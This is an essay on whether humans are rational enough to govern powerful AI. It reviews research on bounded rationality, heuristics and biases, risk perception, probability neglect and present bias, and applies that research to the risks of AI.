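# Are Humans Rational Enough to Govern Powerful AI? Bounded Rationality, Curiosity and the Adoption of Risky Technologies

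## What would it mean to be rational enough to govern powerful AI?

Powerful AI means AI systems that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of human experts, or that can cause harm on a national or global scale. Governing it means deciding whether to build such systems, where to use them and when to hold them back. The people who make those decisions have limited time and information, and many other things to attend to. Whether they can decide well enough is partly a question about AI, but it also depends on what counts as a rational choice for someone who cannot know or calculate everything, which economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over since the 1950s.

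Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, when he was arguing against a much more demanding standard of rational choice. Many researchers still measure human error against that standard.

### The classical standard

On the classical view, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that person's own lights. To find an option's expected utility, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

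EU(option) = Σ probability(outcome) × utility(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility equals the amount of money, the gamble's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A second gamble has the same prizes but a two-thirds chance of losing, so its expected utility is ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. The first gamble is better than the second, and better than not playing. But utility need not match the amount of money. Someone who needs that €10 for tonight's dinner might assign the loss a utility of −30 and the win a utility of +20. The first gamble then has an expected utility of −5, so this person should decline it.

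John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Such a person can compare any two gambles, and their preferences never run in a circle. Giving both options the same chance of being replaced by a third gamble does not change which one they prefer. No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, so for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify any chance of human extinction, however small, rejects this last condition.

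*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) lists what the theory of rational choice requires of a real person. The person must be able to describe every outcome in advance, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. They must also rank all the outcomes on a single scale and attach definite probabilities to them. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory, noted that it would require a person betting on a remote digit of π to work the digit out, even if the work cost more than the prize (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

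### Stopping at good enough

In Simon's alternative, a person scores outcomes more simply, as either satisfactory or not. Psychologists call the dividing line the aspiration level. The person looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets this level. Simon named this satisficing in 1956.

His main illustration is the sale of a house. The owner considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must answer each before seeing the next. Suppose they are $13,500, $14,200 and $15,400. The owner refuses the first two and accepts the third, without finding out whether a fourth buyer would have paid $17,000.

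Simon compared this with the ideal rule, under which the lowest price worth accepting on any given day equals the average the owner could expect by refusing and carrying on optimally. Take a three-day sale with one offer a day, equally likely to be $14,000, $15,000 or $16,000, where the owner must sell on the last day. The last day is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the cut-off on day two. Day two is then worth (16,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) ÷ 3, or about $15,333, which is the cut-off on day one. An owner who had settled on $15,000 would take an offer of $15,000 on the first day and give up $333 on average. But this owner does not need to know the odds, whereas the ideal rule requires the probability of every offer on every later day, which sellers hardly ever know. Simon thought a sensible seller would start high, watch the offers and adjust.

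The saving in effort can be enormous. Simon tried a similar method on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each side gives about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines because he searched only for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

Two further details in Simon's account bear on dangerous technology. First, aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. This is harmless in a slow housing market but more worrying if a safety standard drops because nobody can meet it. Second, Simon describes in a footnote how he gave students and friends a business problem with an option that could bring very large profit or ruin, at odds nobody could compute. They disliked that option and, instead of choosing from the list, tried to invent others that depended less on luck. The exercise was informal and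 Simon reported no numbers, so it proves little, but the participants' reaction to incalculable risk was neither reckless nor a calculation of expected utility.

### What departures from the standard show

From the 1970s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented how people's judgements depart from the classical standard. They attributed these departures to heuristics, simple rules of judgement that save effort and are often accurate. A heuristic can also produce a bias, an error in a predictable direction.

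One of Kahneman and Tversky's problems concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. In tests, the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. When asked how likely it is that the cab was Blue, most people answer 80%. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue ones Blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue. So only 12 of the 29 cabs the witness would call Blue, or about 41%, are Blue. They concluded that people had ignored the base rate, the share of each kind of cab in the city.

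Critics have questioned how much such results prove. Some point out that the correct answer depends on assumptions about witnesses that the puzzle never states. Others have shown that rewording a problem can reduce errors. In another problem, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and many judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment in which this error fell from 77% of participants to 27% when they were asked how many women like Linda fit each description. In another experiment, base-rate neglect disappeared when participants drew the cases blindly from an urn. People seem to handle probabilities better when they learn them from experience than from a description.

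The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and denied that a bias is always a fault. He judged heuristics by their ecological rationality, meaning how well they fit the environment in which a person uses them. For example, someone judging which of two cities is larger might use a heuristic called take-the-best. They start with the most reliable clue, perhaps whether a city has a team in the top football league. If that clue separates the two cities, they stop there; if not, they move to the next clue. In computer tests, take-the-best predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method, especially when data were scarce. A complicated model fitted to a small sample picks up chance features of the sample along with the real pattern. The weakness of take-the-best is that someone has to know beforehand which clues are most reliable, and that knowledge comes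 from many earlier cases.

A more recent approach tries to keep the mathematics of the classical standard while admitting the limits. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one with the highest value after subtracting the cost of thinking:

value = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort spent

Suppose a quick rule gives results worth 90 points and takes 5 points of effort, while a careful method gives results worth 100 and takes 20. After subtracting effort, the quick rule is better, 85 to 80. If the stakes are a hundred times higher and the effort stays the same, the careful method is better, 9,980 to 8,995. The same person's habit of mind can therefore be sensible for choosing lunch but poor for approving a reactor.

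Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation already for the kinds of situation that people and their ancestors have met, so people don't need to solve it in their heads. They also describe their approach as a method for building models, not a new norm for judging people, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational humans are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes turn the method into a claim that people do use their limited resources well. The objection is fair as a warning, because explaining why an error might have been worth making does not show that it was.

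Much of the disagreement about human rationality is over which standard to use. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether judgements are consistent with logic and probability theory, while Gigerenzer asks whether they are accurate. Psychologists had usually found people nearly optimal at movement and poor at gambles. A 2013 experiment by Jarvstad and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tested people on finger-pointing, arithmetic and gambles, and found that most of this difference disappeared under a single standard. People did well at both movement and gambles by the measure usually used for movement, and badly at both by the measure usually used for gambles. So neither a list of biases nor good results at judging city sizes can on its own settle whether humans are fit to govern AI.

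### Rational enough for what?

One philosophical argument for a less demanding standard of rationality is that if "ought" implies "can", nobody is obliged to meet a standard that no human could meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates this with the rule that a person's beliefs should never contradict each other. Testing just 140 independent beliefs would mean checking about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Defenders of ideal standards reply that people can still use an unreachable ideal as a guide, since an adult who checks more beliefs does better than a child who checks few.

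The argument can excuse a person who did everything humanly possible, but it does not make the technology any safer. If governing a technology takes more foresight than people have, then they are not rational enough to govern it, even if they can't be blamed for failing.

Whether people are "rational enough" therefore depends on the task. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* defines even the classical notion of rational behaviour relative to given goals and conditions. The essay series *Inquiry under bounds* similarly says that a way of thinking can be quick and accurate in one environment and slow and inaccurate in another. People are rational enough for a task when the methods they actually use, with the information and time they have, keep serious errors to a level acceptable for that task.

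People can be right most of the time and still make serious errors. Fewer than 3% of credit-card transactions are fraudulent, so a rule that calls every transaction honest is right more than 97% of the time but never detects fraud. Someone who predicted that each new technology would cause no catastrophe could build up a similar record. A false alarm restrains a safe technology, and a missed alarm lets through a harmful one. How many of one are worth tolerating to avoid the other depends on how much harm each does.

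### Why powerful AI is a hard case

Several features of powerful AI remove the conditions under which limited minds do well. One is that there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. Smaller AI failures give some evidence about larger ones, but how much is debatable. The lack of a record is a problem for every theory above. Expected utility needs probabilities, take-the-best needs a tested ranking of clues, and Lieder and Griffiths concede that a heuristic can be adapted only to the information that people or their ancestors have acquired about the world.

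Some of the harms may also be irreversible. Simon's house seller learns by setting a price, watching what happens and adjusting it, which works because a bad day does little harm and the seller can try again the next day. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and a society that lost control of its most capable systems might not get a chance to try again.

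Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), argues that AI systems make decisions faster than any court could review them, by processes that even their engineers cannot fully explain. He adds that human institutions were opaque before AI, but that people could at least question a flawed human judgement and appeal against it. AI extends the bounds Simon described, but Marwala goes too far when he writes that it breaks them, because all computation takes energy and time. The people overseeing AI also keep the bounds they had.

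Lastly, the benefits tend to come before the harms. A company can sell a useful system this year, while the damage it might do is uncertain and years away. Simon suggested that people facing a series of choices could score each one twice, once for its immediate benefit and once for the position it leaves them in for later choices. AI's immediate benefits can be measured in sales and saved labour, but the later position is much harder to score and therefore easier to leave out.

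### Where rationality can fail, and whose

Most research on biases concerns errors that individuals make, such as misjudging a probability, ignoring a distant harm or stopping a search too soon.

A group can fail even when every member reasons well. Several companies may each have good reason to move faster as long as their rivals do, and together they may reach a speed that none of them wanted. Correcting individual biases would not help, because the problem can arise without them.

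Institutions are a separate level, since they exist largely to make up for the limits of individuals. Simon observed that if everyone had the full rationality of classical theory, the problems of structuring an organisation would mostly vanish. Real organisations divide attention, keep records and have some people check others' work. But they too act on simplified models of the world, and an agency may guard carefully against the last danger while no department takes responsibility for a new one.

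The people who decide about AI also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. Members of the public decide as users, workers and voters. One person's choice hardly changes the outcome, so it can be reasonable not to study the subject. Economists call this rational ignorance. Many people copy others, which is a quick way to learn but also spreads mistakes. Developers, both the companies that build AI systems and their employees, know the most about the systems and collect much of the early benefit. Marwala worries that their ability to understand and challenge what AI does is becoming a form of power. Officials can make rules for everyone and order a developer to stop, but they often have to rely on that developer for the evidence that would justify the order.

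## How do people judge dangers they have never experienced?

A catastrophe from powerful AI is a speculative danger, meaning a harm that has not yet happened and whose probability people must estimate by argument because there are no past cases. People had to judge the dangers of nuclear reactors in the same way when reactors were new. Since the late 1960s, engineers and psychologists have studied how people make such judgements.

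### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1969 article, the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk people would tolerate. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its older technologies by trial and error, so their death rates could be used as a guide for newer ones. For example, he counted about four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt conventional power station and took this as a standard for nuclear plants. He also concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from dangers that others impose on them.

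But a death rate reveals a preference only if people knew about the danger and could have refused it. The method also needs a record of deaths, which a new technology does not have. In *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's results, Otway and Cohen (1975) named psychometric surveys, in which people rate hazards on numerical scales, as one way to find out which risks a society will accept.

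The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues ran the best-known survey of this kind in 1978. Members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The scales included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how well science understands it, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it.

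Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Fischhoff's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many ratings, and found that two accounted for most of the pattern. One was dread risk, which came to mean that people feel a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The other was unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) brought this work to a wider audience. It was meant to help officials anticipate how the public would respond to a hazard, since well-intended policies may fail without that understanding.

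Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of almost every scale. In a follow-up, League members, students, members of a business club and professional risk experts described it in much the same way but disagreed about how risky it was. The League members and the students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimated deaths per year, while the public also considered the possibility of a disaster.

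Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The new participants ranked the hazards by risk in nearly the same order as the original participants (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be identical). Some of their average ratings are below. For perceived risk, each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it. The other columns use scales from 1 to 7.

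| Hazard | Perceived risk | Involuntary | Controllable | Catastrophic | Dread | Old and familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Bicycles | 20 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 6.4 |

Participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, least controllable and newest of the 30 items, even though reactors had first supplied electricity about six decades earlier. They rated smoking high in risk but low in dread, so people can recognise that something familiar is deadly without feeling much alarm about it.

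A high risk score did not always lead to a demand for more safety. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet on average participants considered that level acceptable, while those who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be nearly eight times safer. In 1978 perceived risk had correlated strongly with the wish to reduce it, at 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance in a small sample.

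Several recent surveys have used the psychometric approach to study AI, including *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares Germany and China, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). These surveys focus on how people weigh AI's perceived risks against its benefits, and do not place AI on the axes of dread and unfamiliarity that Slovic used for nuclear power.

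People may well judge different kinds of AI differently. A person who uses a chatbot to write a letter chooses to do so, can stop at any time and is unlikely to feel dread. Most people exposed to a system that could cause harm on a national scale would not have chosen the exposure and would find it hard to control, and even scientists would understand the system poorly. Someone who answers a survey question about "AI" could have either kind in mind, which makes polls on AI risk harder to interpret.

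### What comes easily to mind

The psychometric surveys show which hazards worry people, but not how people reach those judgements. Kahneman and Tversky proposed one mechanism, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

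*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), reviews evidence on biases in how people judge risks. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective coverage (0.85 and 0.89). These correlations don't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may choose stories that readers already find striking, but in either case people overestimated how common vivid deaths were.

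Availability can also make people underestimate a danger that has no past cases. In a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, the geographer Robert Kates found that the worst flood they remembered seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they prepared for. Later research found that dams and levees made floods less frequent but raised the average yearly damage. Because people felt protected, they took fewer precautions, and the floods that did get through were far more destructive.

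Yudkowsky concluded that people tend to assume the small hazards they have experienced are the worst that could happen, and that they may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody remembers one. The flood research supports the first claim quite well. The second is an extrapolation, since people may also judge the risk by extinctions they have seen in films.

### Liking, risk and benefit

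The more useful people find a technology, the less dangerous they tend to think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* lists this inverse relationship as a consistent finding across technologies. This is strange, because risk and benefit are separate questions. If anything, the riskier technologies in use should be more useful, since people have little reason to keep one that is both dangerous and useless.

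In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues suspected that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by whether they like it, which they called the affect heuristic. To test this, they gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. There were four versions, which described the benefits as high, the benefits as low, the risks as high or the risks as low. Each version covered only risks or only benefits and gave no logical reason to change one's mind about the other.

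Yudkowsky reports that people who were told only that the risks were greater also saw fewer benefits, and those told only that the benefits were smaller also saw greater risks. Finucane's team also found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit became much stronger when people had to answer quickly. This fits their explanation, because people in a hurry have less time to consider risks and benefits separately.

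Fox-Glassman and Weber, however, found no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across their 30 items, and neither had the 1978 survey. The method probably explains the difference. In the 2013 survey, one group rated risks and another rated benefits, and each group was instructed to ignore the other quality. Because each person gave only one kind of rating, their general liking for a technology could not link the two. So the inverse relationship may depend a good deal on the same person making both judgements, as voters and consumers usually do.

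Knowledge seems to weaken the effect. Yoav Ganzach found in 2001 that financial analysts judging unfamiliar stocks expected the "good" ones to have both high returns and low risk. For stocks they knew well, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts. Yudkowsky describes a similar change in his own thinking. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After studying the subject in more detail, he still expected the greatest benefits from it, but he also considered it a more difficult risk than the others.

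The affect heuristic matters for powerful AI because the same ability can produce both the benefit and the danger. A system that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them and those who exploit them. Someone who relies on the heuristic would hear about the system's skill and conclude that it was safer.

### Large numbers and vivid outcomes

Experiments have found that people can be surprisingly insensitive to how bad or how probable an outcome is, although expected utility depends on both.

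William Desvousges and colleagues told people in 1993 that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how much extra tax they would pay for nets to cover them. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. This is scope neglect, a failure to adjust a response to the size of the problem. People with limited budgets can't be expected to pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, but an increase of 10% is very small.

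Kahneman and colleagues suggested that readers imagine one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that this image largely determines how much they say they would pay. Other researchers think people pay for the satisfaction of helping, or give whatever they would give to any environmental cause. Each group also saw only one number, and someone who doesn't know how many birds there are can't easily tell whether 20,000 is a lot.

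The pattern extends to human deaths. In a 1995 study of chlorinated drinking water, researchers raised the stated risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600 times as much. The amount people would pay to remove the risk rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times as much. Yudkowsky infers that a threat to 100 million people will not seem ten times as urgent as a threat to 10 million. If he is right, concern about AI will grow far less than it should as the possible harm increases from a local accident to a global catastrophe.

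In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say how much they would pay to avoid that chance. When the outcome was losing $20, the typical answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. When it was a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, in which people focus on a vivid outcome and give little weight to its odds.

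A person who neglects probability will worry about a frightening AI scenario almost regardless of how likely it is. That may be far too much worry if the chance is one in a billion and too little if it is one in three. The danger also has to be vivid to cause this worry. A long argument about how an AI system might acquire the wrong goals may not help the reader picture the danger, and a probability alone may cause little fear.

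### Rare events on paper and in experience

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, gives a more exact account of how people treat small probabilities. When they offered people a choice between a sure gain of 5 Israeli pounds and a 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining 5,000, 72% took the long shot. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. In both cases, the two options have the same expected value. The first choice is like buying a lottery ticket and the second is like buying insurance, and both make sense if people give a 1-in-1,000 chance more weight than they should.

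In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability *p* with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ measures how far a person's decision weights depart from the true odds. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Kahneman and Tversky estimated a typical value of 0.69 for losses, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4% and a 99% chance a weight of about 94%. Because a decision weight is not a belief, a person may know that the chance is 1% and still act as if it were 4%. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that the theory is unreliable for extremely small probabilities, which people sometimes exaggerate and sometimes treat as zero.

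People in all these experiments were told the odds. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read descriptions of gambles with people who had to discover the odds themselves. The second group saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one to play for real. One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the people who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled. In general, people gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learned about them from experience.

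Part of the reason is that the typical participant pressed the buttons only about 15 times in total. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. A person who never sees it may be responding sensibly to an unrepresentative sample. Participants also tended to give more weight to their latest draws, so an early loss had less influence.

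The same arithmetic applies to a dangerous technology, but with much longer waits between draws. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. The probability of ten calm years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe technology. Ten calm years therefore do little to distinguish the two cases. A person who began by thinking them equally likely should, after a decade without a catastrophe, still give the dangerous case a probability of 0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 1), or about 47%. Over a century, the dangerous technology would have a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

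Calm years are stronger evidence against large risks than against small ones. If the yearly risk is 10%, there is only a 35% chance of ten calm years in a row, so after such a decade the same person should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 26%. For a yearly risk of 1%, the same reduction would take about a century of calm. These calculations assume the technology stays the same. AI systems change from one year to the next, so a calm decade with less capable systems is even weaker evidence about their successors.

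Most people have now read descriptions of a possible AI catastrophe and have also used AI products many times without experiencing one. Hertwig's results suggest that a person could express serious concern after reading a warning and still keep using and buying the products. Experience would not help much in judging the rare danger, because even thousands of harmless conversations with a chatbot provide much less evidence about what a more capable system might do with more freedom to act than they do about chatbots.

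### Yudkowsky on global catastrophes

Yudkowsky wrote his review for a volume of essays on global catastrophic risks. He thought that if humanity destroyed itself, it would probably be by mistake, since even reckless people need a world in which to enjoy their profits. He therefore looked for the errors most likely to lead to that outcome.

People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, and to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They consistently preferred the first bet, though it wins 48% of the time and the second wins 52%. Yudkowsky thinks human extinction resembles the second bet because any one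 of many causes would be enough, including causes nobody has thought of. Someone who dismisses each threat as improbable may never consider their combined probability.

Another error is overconfidence, which affects experts too. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 in 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Seven well-known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges did. Yudkowsky cites as another example his own past claim that AI had a 90% chance of being developed between 2005 and 2025, which he later called "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for so precise a forecast.

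Hindsight can make a disaster seem easier to predict than it was. In an experiment based on a legal case, people judged whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that might cause a flood. Of those given only what the city knew beforehand, 76% said the flood was too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% said the city was negligent. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight made no difference.

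Yudkowsky is less convincing on whether these errors can be reduced. He writes that the conjunction fallacy, the mistake in the Linda problem, has persisted in every test meant to explain it away, and he stresses that financial incentives do not usually eliminate biases. But a bias can persist and still shrink considerably, as the Linda error did when researchers reworded the question. In a later experiment by Charness and colleagues, the share of participants who made the error fell from 58% to 33% when the researchers offered a small payment for the correct answer, and to 17% when participants could discuss the problem with two others.

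He also acknowledged that there were no experiments specifically on how people think about existential risks, so he had to rely on studies of other subjects, such as birds, marbles and drawbridges. He suspected that people switch to a different way of thinking when the subject is the end of humanity, discussing it more calmly than they would the death of a child, but he labelled this a personal observation.

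### Can a list of biases explain attitudes to AI?

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, applied a longer list to AI. Researchers have named more than 200 biases. Roy-Stang and Davies chose those that seemed most relevant to AI from several existing lists, including Yudkowsky's, and dropped any with less convincing evidence or no meaningful example. For each of the roughly twenty left, they described how it might affect developers, policymakers or the public, and often suggested a remedy and an experiment.

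Some of their examples suggest that people worry too little. Normalcy bias, the tendency to expect life to go on as usual, may make people slow to respond to warning signs. The ostrich effect, or avoiding bad news, could lead a developer to overlook evidence that a project is unsafe. Developers may also overestimate how well they can control their systems, and earlier research on financial traders suggests that stress and competition strengthen this illusion.

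But many of the biases could make people either overestimate or underestimate the danger. As Roy-Stang and Davies point out, someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI more dangerous than it is, while a company that keeps repeating that its products are safe may persuade people that they are. People may also see a trend towards safety in a run of successes, or towards disaster in a coincidental series of accidents. Those who already distrust AI may take a few rare failures as proof that it is uncontrollable, and so support precautions that hold back useful technology.

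This flexibility makes the lists easy to misuse. A critic can blame public worry about AI on films and headlines, or public calm on the absence of past catastrophes. Both explanations appeal to availability, and neither shows that the public is wrong. Yudkowsky warned that every uncomfortable truth "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". He advised showing that someone has the facts wrong before looking for a psychological explanation. He noted that estimating the chance of an asteroid strike requires studying astronomy and the historical record, rather than criticizing the people who worry about asteroids.

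Roy-Stang and Davies's work is most useful as a set of hypotheses. They did not measure any of these biases in decisions about AI. They chose the biases by judgement and mostly wrote about what could happen. Some of the underlying research is disputed, as they acknowledge for certain studies of priming, the idea that exposure to a word or image unconsciously changes later behaviour. Several biases also overlap, so a longer list does not necessarily mean more sources of error.

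Those hypotheses are harder to test for AI than for causes of death, where Lichtenstein could compare people's estimates with mortality statistics. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so researchers can't establish whether people overestimate or underestimate it.

A researcher can still check whether people's judgements are consistent with each other. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest testing whether people think Meta is more likely to create human-level AI this century than anyone at all, Meta included. That would be an error whatever the true probability. They also propose showing people headlines that put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 and measuring how much their attitudes change. Nearly equal changes would suggest probability neglect. Another proposal is a game in which an AI partner follows a player's instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time,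 and the player then rates how much control they had. Because the experimenter sets the true figure, this test could directly detect an illusion of control, at least in a game.

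## Why do uncertain dangers weigh less than profits at hand?

A person can judge a danger fairly accurately and still do little about it because there is money to be made in the meantime. The profits from a new AI system tend to come sooner than any harm it might do. Experts also disagree about whether the harm will happen, and much of it would fall on people other than those who profit. Researchers have proposed that people give such a harm less weight because they undervalue whatever comes later, ignore small probabilities, think only vaguely about remote events, or believe what suits them. The evidence for some of these explanations is much better than for others.

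### Present bias

Most people would rather have money today than next year. Economists describe this with a discount factor, δ (delta), which multiplies the value of an outcome once for every year of delay. Someone who discounts only in this way is impatient but consistent. If they turn down a deal a year ahead, they will still turn it down when the time comes.

Present bias is extra weight given to what happens now over everything later. In 1997, the American economist David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, represented it with a second number, β (beta), which is less than 1 and applies to all later outcomes:

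total value = value now + β × (δ × value in 1 year + δ² × value in 2 years + …)

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used the same formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about later ones. Laibson used it for the conflict between a person's present and future preferences.

Someone with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, meaning no ordinary impatience, is offered a gain of 10 now in return for a loss of 12 next year. The loss counts as only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so they accept. If they hear about the same deal a year in advance, both the gain and the loss are in the future, so the gain counts as 7 and the loss as 8.4, and they refuse. But if they can reconsider when the year is up, they will accept.

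Discounting at the same rates can explain why people keep putting off precautions. Suppose safety work costs 10 this year and prevents a loss of 12 next year. The prevented loss counts as only 8.4 today, so the work doesn't seem worth doing now. Doing it next year does seem worthwhile, because the cost then counts as 7 and the benefit, a year after that, still counts as 8.4. A developer with these preferences would sincerely plan to do the work for the next version, then postpone it again. Laibson assumed that people foresee this problem and put their savings into pensions and houses, where they can't easily spend them, while George Akerlof, who had studied the case where δ is 1, assumed that people don't foresee it.

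A β of 0.7 is a strong present bias for decisions about money. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and puts β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. At 0.938, the loss of 12 would count as about 11.3, and the person would refuse the deal. They would accept it only if their β were below about 0.83. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, also found present bias on average, but their 220 estimates varied widely between studies.

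Present bias probably explains less about a company's choices than about a person's diet, because companies mostly deal in money. Ordinary discounting can have a much larger effect. A firm that expects a return of 10% a year on its investments will treat a loss of 100 in twenty years as a loss of about 15 today, without being inconsistent. Economists have used models of growth and extinction to study the separate question of whether a government should discount human lives in the same way.

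Neither kind of discounting greatly reduces the weight of a danger that may be close. At a β of 0.938 and a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss five years away keeps about 73% of its weight. Someone who thinks powerful AI could cause a catastrophe within five years must have some other reason for ignoring it.

### Risks too small to consider

One possible reason is that the danger seems too unlikely to bother with. Insurance is useful for studying this because it puts a price on protection against rare disasters. The American economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues have studied since the 1970s why so many people exposed to floods and earthquakes do not buy it. Kunreuther and Pauly note in *Ignoring Disaster* (2001) that people often do not insure against rare, large losses even when the terms are very favourable.

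The laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is odd, because most people can absorb a small loss but a large one could ruin them. One explanation is that when an event's probability falls below a "threshold of concern", people treat it as impossible and don't consider how bad it would be.

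A threshold below which people ignore risks seems to conflict with prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. But people differ. In a 1993 experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, many participants bid $0 for insurance against an unlikely loss, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Averaging two such groups could make everyone seem moderately worried, when some people were very worried and others not at all.

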